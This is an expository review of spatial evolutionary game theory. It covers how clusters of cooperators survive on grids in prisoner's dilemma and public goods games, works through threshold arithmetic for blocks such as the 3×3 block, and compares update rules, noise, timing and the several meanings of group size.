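# Clusters of cooperators in spatial evolutionary games, and the effect of group size

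## The games, the grid and the meanings of group size

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators. One of its oldest problems is explaining why microbes, animals and people cooperate. A cooperator gives something up to benefit others, and a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up, so defectors should do better and crowd the cooperators out. Researchers have spent decades looking for conditions under which cooperation can last.

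In spatial evolutionary games, researchers place simulated players on a grid or a network, have each one play only with its neighbours, and let players copy neighbours who do well. In many of these simulations, cooperation first collapses, then grows back from a few compact clusters of cooperators (connected patches on the grid) that survive. Researchers usually call this kind of survival network reciprocity. It happens because cooperators mostly meet other cooperators when players meet only their neighbours. It is less clear whether smaller groups cooperate more, or recover faster, partly because researchers have used "group size" for several different quantities.

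### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), but two defectors each receive less than two cooperators do (P < R).

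Martin Nowak and Robert May, whose 1992 simulations opened this line of research, reduced the four payoffs to one adjustable number by setting R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, with b above 1. This weakens the dilemma, since a player facing a defector gets nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field, report that a slightly negative S gives the same qualitative behaviour on a grid. The simplification makes scores easy to read, since a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours scores 3 for the round and a defector in the same spot scores 3b.

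Many later papers use a different special case, the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit. Confusingly, this benefit is also written b. The payoffs are R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of G players either puts one unit into a common pool or keeps it. The total is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all G members, contributors or not. With n contributors in the group, the payoffs are:

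- for a contributor, rn/G − 1
- for a defector, rn/G

When G = 5 and r = 3, one unit contributed to the pool becomes three, and each of the five members, including the contributor, receives 0.6 units. This return per unit contributed, r/G, determines whether contributing increases the contributor's own payoff.

| Contributors among the other four | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for defecting |
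|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player gets 0.4 (1 − r/G) more by defecting than by cooperating. If all five therefore defect, each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if all had cooperated.

This comparison is easy to confuse with one between players in the same group. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that a defector always earns more than a contributor in its group, by exactly the cost of contributing. With four contributors and one defector, for instance, the defector has 2.4 and the others have 1.4 each. This gap of one unit is the same at any r, so if r is larger than G, a player raises its own payoff by contributing but still earns less than the defectors in its group.

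When G = 2 and r is between 1 and 2, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and McAvoy note that a public goods game in a larger group is equivalent to a set of pairwise donation games among its members, at least when the population has no structure. On a network, some members of a group may be unable to interact as a pair, in which case results for pairs may not apply to groups.

### Why cooperation dies out in a well-mixed population

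In a well-mixed population, anyone may meet anyone, and no one has lasting neighbours. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, state the assumption that the co-players in each group are a random sample from a very large population, whatever the focal player's strategy.

The result follows in a few lines. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. The other G − 1 members of a group then include (G − 1)x cooperators on average, and this number is the same for a cooperator as for a defector. A defector expects r(G − 1)x/G. A cooperator expects that same amount, plus r/G from its own unit, minus the 1 it paid. The difference is r/G − 1, and x has dropped out of it. In the standard equation for this kind of competition, the replicator equation, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

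x(1 − x)(r/G − 1).

When r is below G, this is negative for every mixture of the two types, so cooperators decline until none remain. In the example, the last bracket is −0.4. When r is above G, it is positive and cooperators take over.

The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Fáth let each player meet a limited number of co-players, drawn at random each time, and find that cooperation disappears whatever that number is. Having few partners is therefore not enough to protect cooperation. If each player meets only four co-players per round but they are redrawn every time, the population still behaves as well-mixed. A grid also keeps each player's partners the same from round to round.

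### The grid

The standard grid is a square of L × L sites with one player on each. Its edges wrap around, so a player on the far right is next to a player on the far left. Two neighbourhoods are common. The von Neumann neighbourhood is the four sites above, below, left and right. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites, for a total of eight. A player's number of neighbours is called its degree, k.

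In the prisoner's dilemma, each player plays once with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. In the public goods game, each player and its k neighbours form a group of size G = k + 1. A player also belongs to the groups centred on each of its neighbours, and its score is the sum of its payoffs from all these groups. With four neighbours, a player takes part in five games of five players each, and with eight neighbours, in nine games of nine players each.

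Because the groups overlap, players also share games with others who are not their neighbours. On the four-neighbour grid, each player shares at least one game with twelve others, the four neighbours and eight players two steps away.

Scores on a grid depend on how the players are arranged. Suppose r = 3 and cooperators fill one half of a four-neighbour grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator on the border belongs to groups with 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 contributors. It receives 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 and contributes 5, which leaves 5.8. The defector facing it belongs to groups with 1, 1, 1, 4 and 0 contributors and gets 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The cooperator earns more, even though a well-mixed population would lose all its cooperators at this value of r. However, a single defector in the middle of the cooperating half earns more than the cooperators around it. Each of its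 five groups has four contributors, so it gets 12, while each cooperator next to it gets 8.8. Whether a cluster lasts depends on whether straight borders or lone defectors inside the cluster come up more often.

### Two ways of copying

An update rule determines whether a player copies another player's strategy. The simplest rule is to copy the best. After each round, every player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) lists two other names for this rule, "unconditional imitation" and "imitate the best". Nowak and May used it with all players updating simultaneously. This process involves no randomness, so the starting pattern determines every later one.

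The other common rule involves chance. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K]).

Physicists know this as the Fermi function. The probability is one half when the two payoffs are equal, and it rises towards 1 as the neighbour's lead grows. The parameter K is the noise. According to Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, players copy only those who earn more as K approaches zero, but at any higher K they sometimes copy those who earn less. When K is very large, the probability of copying approaches one half whatever the value of r, according to *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016).

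Of the two players at the straight border, the cooperator scores 1.6 more. With K = 0.5, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.96 if it picks that neighbour, while the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.04 if it picks the defector. With K = 5, these probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, so the difference in score has little effect. Scores are sums over G games, so larger groups also tend to produce larger differences. Many researchers therefore scale K with G when they compare group sizes.

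Under the Fermi rule, players usually update one at a time in random order, and one time step (a "Monte Carlo step") gives each player one chance to update on average. This design is still in use. *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (2025) starts from the same wrapped grid, two neighbourhoods and formula.

Neither rule can bring back a strategy that has vanished, which is why Szabó and Fáth call imitation "non-innovative". Any recovery of cooperation therefore has to start from cooperators who survived the collapse. On a small grid, the last clusters may die out by chance. To avoid this, Perc and colleagues recommend grids with sides of 200 to 1,600 players, and runs of between ten thousand and a million time steps before measuring the result.

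### Four things called group size

"Group size" can refer to any of these:

- the number of players in one game, G
- the number of neighbours each player has, k
- the number of players whom a player may copy
- the total population, N

On the standard grid, the first three change together. Going from four neighbours to eight raises G from 5 to 9, doubles the number of players one can copy, and raises the number of games each player plays from 5 to 9. If cooperation then changes, any of these could be the cause.

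Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó varied group size without changing the number of neighbours, by comparing games of two players with games of five on a grid where each player has four neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, studied games of 5 to 445 players on a square grid. For each size they tested three rules for whom a player could copy: only its four nearest neighbours, anyone in the group centred on it, or anyone in any group it belonged to. Szabó and Fáth describe the general idea as two separate networks over the same players, one for playing and one for learning. The two networks usually coincide in pairwise games but usually differ in group games. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that in the common set-up for group games, a player can imitate fewer players than it plays with.

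Total population also matters, mostly when it is small. In Hauert and McAvoy's results for a well-mixed population of N players, the threshold for cooperation is r = G(N − 1)/(N − G), compared with r = G in an infinite population. For groups of five, this is 5.2 with 100 players and 6.3 with 20. With only five players there is a single group, and no value of r is high enough. This is because defectors earn one unit more than cooperators in the same group. Cooperators can make up for that only if they are more often in groups with many cooperators, which is impossible when there is only one group.

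### Three outcomes, and uniform rules

"More cooperation" is ambiguous too. It can mean that cooperators survive at a lower r, or that they make up a larger share of the population once it has settled. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) gives 3.74 as the lowest r at which cooperators survive on the four-neighbour grid, with groups of five and moderate noise. This is well below the well-mixed threshold of 5. In the same model, however, cooperators take over completely only above r = 5.49, so between 5 and 5.49 some defectors survive on the grid, while a well-mixed population would have none.

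Group size can affect these two measures in opposite ways. When Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó increased the number of players in each game from two to five, cooperators survived at a lower return per unit contributed, but needed a slightly higher return to take over the whole grid.

The remaining outcome is the speed of recovery, or how quickly cooperation rises again after its early fall. Measuring it requires a record of the whole run, not just the final share of cooperators, because a population could recover quickly to a modest level or slowly to a high one. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, tracked runs over time on a random network with groups of many sizes. After the initial drop, cooperation rose fastest and reached its highest level in the smallest groups.

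That result comes from what Lee and colleagues call the traditional model, in which every group has the same r whatever its size. Szabó and Fáth mention a related assumption, that all players follow the same update rule. Under uniform rules, both assumptions hold.

Using the same r for every group size gives small groups an easier dilemma, even before any cluster has formed. With r = 4, each unit contributed returns 0.8 to its contributor in a group of five, but only 0.4 in a group of ten. Researchers can instead hold r/G fixed, so that r grows with the group, and this may change how small and large groups compare.

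## 1992 to 1994: Clusters of cooperators survive on a grid

The political scientist Robert Axelrod put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid in 1984, before Nowak and May did. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) describes his version. Each player played a repeated game with its four neighbours and then switched to the strategy of its most successful neighbour. Axelrod placed a single permanent defector among players who cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move. Defection spread in snowflake patterns that left islands of cooperators.

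Axelrod's cooperators could retaliate against a defector in later rounds. Cooperation still survived in Nowak and May's model, even though its players had no memory and either cooperated with everyone or defected against everyone.

### Nowak and May's simulations

In papers from 1992 and 1993, Nowak and May filled a large grid with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors. After each round, each player adopted the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors. They repeated this for different values of b, the temptation to defect.

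In their best-known result, with eight neighbours and b between 1.8 and 2, the grid never settles. Small clusters of cooperators grow until they come close to one another, then break up, and new clusters form from the pieces. The total number of cooperators nevertheless stays steady. Nowak and Sigmund give their long-run share as about 32%, whatever the starting mixture, whereas it would be zero in a well-mixed population.

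The range from 1.8 to 2 depends on an unusual design choice: each player also played against itself. Nowak and Sigmund trace this to Axelrod's computer tournaments, where each strategy also met its own copy. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's, which makes the dilemma milder. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, leaves it out and finds the same constantly changing patterns between b = 1.6 and b = 1.67, with roughly 30% cooperators. The patterns therefore occur without self-play, but over a much narrower range and at a lower temptation.

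Without self-play, Nowak's grids of 100 × 100 players look like this as b rises:

- At b = 1.10, most players cooperate, and thin lines of defectors run between them without changing.
- At b = 1.35, the defectors form a connected network whose lines alternate between one and three cells wide.
- At b = 1.55, the network is irregular and no longer moves, and cooperators are still the majority.
- At b = 1.65, defectors are the majority, and clusters of cooperators form and break up all the time.
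- At b = 1.70, a few clusters of cooperators sit motionless among defectors.

These changes come in steps. A cooperator with eight neighbours scores a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector scores a whole number times b. Players copy whoever scored highest, so a small change in b has no effect unless it changes whether a cooperator or a defector has the higher score. This happens at ratios such as 6/5, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3. From the same starting grid, b = 1.61 and b = 1.66 produce exactly the same sequence of patterns.

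The steps disappear in some variants of the game. *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* (2021) adds an influence from the average of the whole population to Nowak and May's rules. In some cases, the share of cooperators then varies continuously with b, changing slope where it would otherwise jump.

### Which blocks survive

A few small calculations explain most of these patterns. They assume a single block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, where each player has eight neighbours, does not play against itself, and copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood.

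A lone cooperator scores 0. Each of the defectors around it scores b, so it defects in the next round.

In a 2×2 block, every cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. A defector outside the block touches at most two cooperators and scores at most 2b, so the top scores tie when b is exactly 3/2. If b is lower, every defector touching the block copies a cooperator, and the block grows from four cooperators to 16, then 36. If b is higher, each of the four cooperators copies a defector, and the block vanishes in one round.

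The 3×3 block behaves differently because it has a centre. The scores in and around it are as follows, with the defectors' scores written as multiples of b:

| b | 2b | 3b | 2b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2b |
| 3b | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3b |
| 2b | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2b |
| b | 2b | 3b | 2b | b |

The highest-scoring defectors are opposite the middle of a side, where they touch three cooperators and score 3b. Each of the eight cooperators on the rim touches the centre, which scores 8, so none of them switches while 3b is less than 8, and the block survives if b is below 8/3. Above that value, the whole rim defects, and the centre, now alone, defects one round later.

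The condition for growth is stricter. The defectors along a side do not touch the centre, so the best cooperator they can copy is the one in the middle of the side, which scores 5. They copy it only if 5 is more than 3b, so the block advances along its sides when b is below 5/3. The defector diagonally outside a corner touches one cooperator, which scores 3, and two defectors that score 2b, so it switches if b is below 3/2. Below 3/2 the block becomes a full 5×5 square, and between 3/2 and 5/3 it becomes the same square without its four corners.

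The same method works for a 2×3 block. The two players in the middle each score 5, so the block grows when b is below 5/3. Above 5/3 it disappears at once, because it has no player with eight cooperating neighbours, whose score of 8 would let the block survive.

| Block of cooperators | Highest score in it | Grows | Holds without growing | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | never | never | always |
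| 2×2 | 3 | b below 3/2 | never | b above 3/2 |
| 2×3 | 5 | b below 5/3 | never | b above 5/3 |
| 3×3 | 8 | b below 5/3 | b from 5/3 to 8/3 | b above 8/3 |

Defectors also have thresholds for spreading. A lone defector among cooperators scores 8b, more than anyone near it, so its eight neighbours copy it. It is then at the centre of a 3×3 patch of defectors and scores 0. Each defector at a corner of the patch touches five cooperators and scores 5b. The patch grows only if 5b is more than 8, the highest score a cooperator can have. Nowak finds that below b = 8/5 the patch either stays at nine players or shrinks and regrows in a short cycle.

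When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, both sides can expand. Cooperators advance along straight borders because 5 is more than 3b, and defectors advance at the corners of their own patches because 5b is more than 8. Each advance changes the shape of the border and lets the other side advance elsewhere, so the grid keeps changing. If each player also plays itself, the comparisons become 6 against 3b and 5b against 9, which gives Nowak and May's range of 1.8 to 2.

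Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves across a grid of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3. A single walker has little effect, but if two collide, they can make cooperation spread in all directions.

### What protection means

Suppose b = 2. The cooperators on the rim of a 3×3 block score 3 or 5, and the highest-scoring defectors next to them score 6. Every rim cooperator has one of these defectors as a neighbour, but it keeps cooperating because it also neighbours the central cooperator, which scores 8.

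Under the copy-the-best rule, a cluster protects its border when each border cooperator touches another cooperator who outscores every defector touching that border cooperator. The border cooperators can score poorly themselves, but at high b only a cooperator sheltered from defectors scores high enough to protect them. The usual explanation is less precise. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of simulations, describes cooperators in clusters as making up for their losses along the boundary. That is a fair description of a cluster as a whole, but a 3×3 block survives at b = 2 even though no cooperator on its rim makes up for its own losses.

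In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) separated the two temptations to defect in the prisoner's dilemma: Greed, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R), and Fear, the loss from being exploited (P − S). Nowak and May had set Fear to zero. Kitts and colleagues varied both, with 1,000 runs for each combination and five starting shares of cooperators.

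They found that Fear hardly affects whether large clusters survive. This is because a sheltered cooperator never meets a defector, so S does not enter its score, and its neighbours keep copying it however little they earn against defectors.

Fear does affect growth. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it scores 5 + 3S, while the defector facing it scores 3T. In one demonstration, Kitts and colleagues kept Greed fixed and lowered Fear by 5%. On Nowak and May's scale, this raised the border cooperator's score from 4.25 to 4.29, just above the defector's unchanged 4.28. Cooperation, which had been confined to small enclaves, then spread widely across the grid. When they raised Fear again, the spread stopped, but the cooperators already gained did not disappear.

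A cluster's survival also depends on what lies just outside it. Kitts and colleagues report that rectangles of 3×3 or more are stable if they contain no defectors and no stray cooperators stand close to their edges. Stray cooperators raise the scores of nearby defectors, which can destroy a cluster that would otherwise survive. At b = 1.7, a defector touching three members of a block scores 5.1, well below the 8 scored by the cooperator at the block's centre. If the defector also touches two stray cooperators, it scores 8.5, and the block members next to it defect.

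The starting share of cooperators matters mostly because it determines whether a good enough cluster appears. When Kitts and colleagues started with only 10% cooperators under the mildest payoffs, average cooperation was moderate because cooperation took over the grid in a few runs and died out in many. Starting with more cooperators usually helped, but under these payoffs starting at 50% did slightly worse than starting at 30%. Their explanation is that defectors do badly near each other and best when alone among cooperators, and more defectors are alone when the starting share of cooperators is higher.

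### From one block to the whole grid

A simulation begins with thousands of irregular clusters that run into each other, so the fate of a single regular block may not predict the outcome. Christoph Hauert studied such basic clusters in a 2001 paper, *Fundamental clusters in spatial 2×2 games*. His 2002 paper, *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared the growth conditions of single blocks with simulations over a wide range of values of T and S.

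Hauert used grids of 51 × 51 players, started them with 20% or 80% cooperators, and measured the share of cooperators between the 25th and 48th rounds. With eight neighbours, a 3×3 block of cooperators grows along its sides if T < S + 5/3, which again comes from comparing 5 + 3S with 3T. If a cooperator loses 0.2 to each defector it meets (S = −0.2), T must be below 1.47, compared with 1.67 when S = 0. In the full simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation persisted roughly up to the limit set by this condition. Hauert concludes that what happens to one 3×3 block is a useful rule of thumb for what happens to the population.

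The prediction works less well in two situations. When 80% of players cooperated at the start, blocks of cooperators that could survive but not grow often formed in the first few rounds, and cooperation then lasted beyond the predicted limit. Even a little randomness in the copying rule wiped these blocks out. Close to the limit, a population can take extremely long to settle, and Hauert notes that runs as short as his tend to overstate the share of the rarer strategy. Other researchers had objected since 1993 that simultaneous updating was unrealistic, but in Hauert's simulations, whether players updated simultaneously mattered much less than randomness in copying.

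Hauert's conditions also allow a first comparison of neighbourhood sizes. On a grid with four neighbours, each member of a 2×2 block scores 2, and a defector next to the block touches only one cooperator and scores b. With S = 0, the block can grow if b is below 2. With eight neighbours, the same block can grow only if b is below 3/2, because each defector beside it can exploit two of its members. Small clusters therefore start growing more easily when players have fewer neighbours.

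Fewer neighbours make it easier for cooperation to start from a small cluster, but also easier for defection to break into a large one. On the four-neighbour grid, a lone defector among cooperators turns into a patch of five, whose outer members each touch three cooperators and score 3b. The patch spreads if 3b is more than 4, the highest score a cooperator can have there, so b must be above 4/3. With eight neighbours, b must be above 8/5. Nowak accordingly finds the constantly changing mixture of the two strategies at lower values of b on the four-neighbour grid, between 4/3 and 3/2, than on the eight-neighbour one. Each game still has two players, however many neighbours a player has.

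### The shapes that remain

For a long time, nobody counted how often each kind of cluster turns up. Segovia-Martin (2026) did this for Nowak and May's game without self-play, in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*. He ran the game 1,000 times for each value of b on a 100 × 100 grid, where each player had eight neighbours and half the players started as cooperators. After 100 rounds, a program sorted the remaining clusters by shape.

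Cooperation stayed high up to about b = 1.55. The average share of cooperators then fell to 0.43 at b = 1.60, 0.21 at 1.65 and 0.0002 at 1.67, just past 5/3. Beyond 5/3, every cluster that lasted was a full rectangle with sides of at least three players, as expected from the arithmetic for the 3×3 block. A share of 0.0002 on this grid is an average of about two cooperators per run. The smallest lasting rectangle has nine, so at least three runs in four must have ended with no cooperators.

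The arithmetic may also explain why the survivors are rectangles and not, say, 3×3 blocks with a bump. If one cooperator is added outside the middle of a side, the player in the middle of that side has six cooperating neighbours and scores 6. The two defectors on either side of the bump can see that score, while they each score 3b. If b is below 2, they switch to cooperating and the bump becomes a complete row. The resulting 3×4 rectangle grows no further when b is above 5/3. Kitts and colleagues also saw rough edges fill in like this in their simulations.

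Segovia-Martin argues that the fall in cooperation near 5/3 is "kinetic", meaning that the toughest clusters remain viable but too few clusters get through the early rounds. The argument fits the decline between 1.60 and 1.66, where rectangles can still grow but irregular clusters stop expanding or fall apart, as one would expect once defectors start winning at corners above 8/5. It fits the final, roughly thousandfold drop between 1.66 and 1.67 less well, because that is where the sides of a rectangle stop advancing. Rectangles survive past this point, but one that cannot grow leaves only nine or twelve cooperators on a grid of 10,000.

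He also treats 5 − 3b as the speed at which a cluster grows, so that growth would slow as b approaches 5/3. But under the copy-the-best rule, only the sign of 5 − 3b matters, so a straight border advances one row per round at both b = 1.1 and b = 1.66.

To test the grid's effect, Segovia-Martin repeated the simulations on a random network in which every player again had eight neighbours. A player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other in such a network, so compact blocks cannot form. Cooperation declined at much lower values of b than on the grid. The share of cooperators was 0.92 at b = 1.10, 0.19 at 1.45 and around 0.001 from 1.55 onward.

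Most of the clusters that survived at high b were stars. The simplest has a hub whose eight neighbours, the leaves, all cooperate. Another common one has two connected hubs and fourteen leaves in total. Each leaf has one cooperating neighbour and seven defecting ones, so it scores only 1. But it touches the hub, which scores 8, while each defector outside touches only one leaf and scores b. A complete star with no other cooperators nearby therefore survives for any b below 8, whereas a 3×3 block survives only for b below 8/3.

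But complete stars seldom form. A hub with only three cooperating leaves scores 3. It can convert a defecting neighbour that touches no other cooperator, since that neighbour scores b. If the neighbour touches one more cooperator, it scores 2b and stays a defector if b is above 3/2. On a random network, stray cooperators next to any of the missing leaves can therefore prevent the star from being completed, and Segovia-Martin attributes the early decline of cooperation to these incomplete stars.

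Rectangles and stars both contain a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. The smallest cluster with such a player is the 3×3 block on the grid and usually the star on the random network. Segovia-Martin proposes that on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the most common surviving clusters at high temptation will contain a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. He has so far tested this only with eight neighbours, one copying rule and a single random network.

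Unlike the star, the block can spread. A complete star on its own stays the same size at every b above 1, because a defector outside it sees a leaf with a score of 1, which is never worth copying. On the grid, neighbours share neighbours, so a defector can exploit three members of a block at once, and the block gives way at a lower temptation than the star does. The shared neighbours also give the cooperators along the block's sides a score of 5, which is enough to make the defectors facing them switch when b is below 5/3.

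## 1993 to 2025: Tests with random timing, noise and other games

In Nowak and May's simulations, all players update at the same time, each copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, and nothing is random after the starting pattern is set. Few real populations behave like that. Researchers have since changed each of these assumptions, and in most versions cooperators survive the prisoner's dilemma over a much narrower range of payoffs.

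### One player at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, doubted that Nowak and May's results applied to real societies, because animals and people have no shared clock to make them all act at once. They repeated one of the simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they got the same symmetrical, constantly changing pattern as Nowak and May. When they let players update one at a time in random order, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any starting pattern with at least one defector. Some cooperation returned when players compared out-of-date scores, and longer delays produced more of it.

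Huberman and Glance do not give their value of b, but they reproduced a pattern that Nowak and May found for b between 1.8 and 2. Timing matters in this range. A short calculation shows that, with eight neighbours and self-play, defectors along a straight border switch to cooperating if b is below 2. When the whole row switches at once, the border moves forward and stays straight.

When only one defector switches, it becomes a bump on the border. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 4b, while the highest-scoring cooperator next to them or the bump scores 7. If b is above 7/4, the bump switches back and the border stays where it was. If b is below 7/4, the bump spreads sideways until the new row of cooperators is complete. Defectors advance at the corners of their own patches when b is above 9/5, so when b is between 9/5 and 2, updating players one at a time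 stops the cooperators' advance but not the defectors'.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 by showing that cooperators and defectors can coexist under one-at-a-time updating at lower values of b, and also when copying is partly random or players stand at irregular positions. Huberman and Glance were still right about the range of b with the most famous patterns.

Real populations probably fall between the two kinds of timing. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), each player updates with probability p in each round. The results suggest that the outcome switches suddenly, at some value of p, between a lasting mixture of strategies and universal defection.

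Timing matters much less in most other games. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) ran a wide range of two-player games with both kinds of updating and usually got similar results. The main exceptions occurred under the copy-the-best rule, when T was above 5/3 and S was slightly positive. They place Huberman and Glance's game in this region, though the match is only approximate because Huberman and Glance's players also played themselves.

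### Noisy copying

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) kept Nowak and May's payoffs and self-play but replaced copy-the-best with the Fermi rule, under which players sometimes copy a neighbour who scored less.

With eight neighbours, cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tested, whereas without randomness they last until b = 2. With four neighbours, they survived up to b = 1.85 at K = 0.1 and b = 1.66 at K = 0.5. At K = 0.5, defectors died out when b was below 1.27, so the two strategies coexisted only between 1.27 and 1.66.

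Noise helps cooperators at low b because it makes small groups of defectors wander. A lone defector on the four-neighbour grid outscores the cooperators around it, so one of them soon copies it. The two defectors then lower each other's scores, and if b is below 4/3, one of them switches to cooperating. If the original defector switches, the defector has in effect moved one site. Wandering groups sometimes meet and merge, and eventually no groups may be left. Under copy-the-best, such groups can stay in place forever.

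The limits of 1.85 and 1.66 are high partly because players also play themselves. In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, Hauert and Szabó (2025) studied the donation game on the four-neighbour grid without self-play. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived only if the cost of cooperating was below 2.1% of the benefit. At that limit, T is about 2% higher than R, compared with 85% in Szabó and Tőke's model at the same noise level.

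Hauert and Szabó also found that the highest cost at which cooperators survive peaks when K is about 0.3, and falls to zero as K approaches zero or becomes very large. This peak at an intermediate K does not appear in models with self-play, or on the eight-neighbour grid, where many of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

### How the last cooperators disappear

Just below the limit, Szabó and Tőke saw scattered colonies of cooperators that drifted, split, merged and sometimes vanished. The share of cooperators fell smoothly to zero as b rose, in proportion to

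(b* − b)^β,

where b* is the value at which cooperators die out and β is close to 0.58. With this exponent, halving the distance to the limit reduces the share of cooperators by about a third.

Physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation, after liquid seeping down through a porous material. Simple models of epidemics also have it. In each case, something spreads between neighbouring sites, can die out locally, and cannot start again once it has disappeared everywhere. Systems with these features tend to have the same exponent near extinction even if they differ in other ways. Szabó and Tőke accordingly got similar exponents at different noise levels, although the limits were far apart.

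To measure cooperation this close to the limit, Hauert and Szabó used grids more than 1,000 players wide and ran them for over a million time steps.

### Copying one neighbour or consulting several

Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, measured how two update rules change the clusters on a four-neighbour grid without self-play. Under pairwise copying, a player compares its score with that of one random neighbour. Under the neighbourhood rule, a player compares the average score of everyone nearby who shares its strategy, itself included, with the average score of neighbours who use the other strategy. Under both rules, the Fermi formula turns the difference into a probability of switching.

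They counted clusters on grids of 100 × 100 players at K = 0.83, at different ratios of the cost of cooperating to its benefit (c/b):

| Rule | c/b | Share of cooperators | Clusters | Largest cluster | Weighted average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.004 | 52% | 77 | 3,042 | 1,925 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.004 | 52% | 439 | 427 | 138 |
| Pairwise | 0.019 | 19% | 99 | 162 | 70 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.221 | 5% | 164 | 19 | 6.6 |

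The weighted average gives large clusters more weight, so it is roughly the size of the cluster that a typical cooperator belongs to. The same share of players cooperate in the first two rows, but they form nearly six times as many clusters under the neighbourhood rule. The last two rows are close to the point where cooperators die out under each rule. With the neighbourhood rule, cooperators survive at a cost more than ten times as high, and their clusters are much smaller.

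Wang and colleagues give the minimum cluster size for survival as 76.18 cooperators under pairwise copying and 6.61 under the neighbourhood rule. The fractions show that these are averages. They describe the typical cluster shortly before cooperation disappears, and individual clusters can be smaller. In the table, both populations near extinction included some cooperators with no cooperating neighbours.

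The neighbourhood rule can sustain a cluster as small as five cooperators in the shape of a plus sign. The centre scores 4 and each arm scores 1, while an arm's three defecting neighbours score 5/3 + 4c/b on average. In a pairwise comparison, the arm always loses to a defector. Under the neighbourhood rule, the arm's score is averaged with the centre's to give 2.5, which is higher than the defectors' average if c/b is below 5/24, or about 0.21. This threshold is close to the limit in the simulations at low noise.

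Copy-the-best protects a 3×3 block in a similar way, because the players on the rim can see the high score at the centre. Pairwise copying does not give the rim this protection. A rim cooperator that picks the centre player keeps its strategy for that step, but it may pick a defector next time and switch.

When the cost is very low, some defectors often survive under the neighbourhood rule in conditions where pairwise copying would eliminate them.

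### Five update rules across four games

Roca and colleagues tested five update rules on 1,681 games. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0, then varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, on grids with four, six or eight neighbours and on random networks with the same numbers of neighbours.

Of the five rules, only copy-the-best substantially increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The grid gave almost no benefit under the other four, which involve chance. Roca and colleagues explain that straight borders advance evenly when copying involves no chance, so the comparison of scores across such a border largely decides the outcome.

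This contradicts Hauert's 2002 study, which found that the grid's benefit hardly depended on the update rule. Hauert stopped his runs after 48 rounds to limit the effects of the grid's finite size. Roca and colleagues object that populations the size of his need well over 1,000 rounds to settle under rules that involve chance. They add that short runs introduce errors of their own, and that only larger grids can reveal the effects of finite size.

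However, Roca and colleagues could have missed a narrow range in which cooperators survive. In the donation game on the four-neighbour grid, cooperators die out at K = 0.1 when T reaches about 1.02 and S about −0.02. Roca and colleagues varied T and S in steps of 0.05, so the first donation game they could test was already beyond this point. Their conclusion that the benefit "practically disappears" is therefore compatible with Hauert and Szabó's finding that cooperators survive at very low costs.

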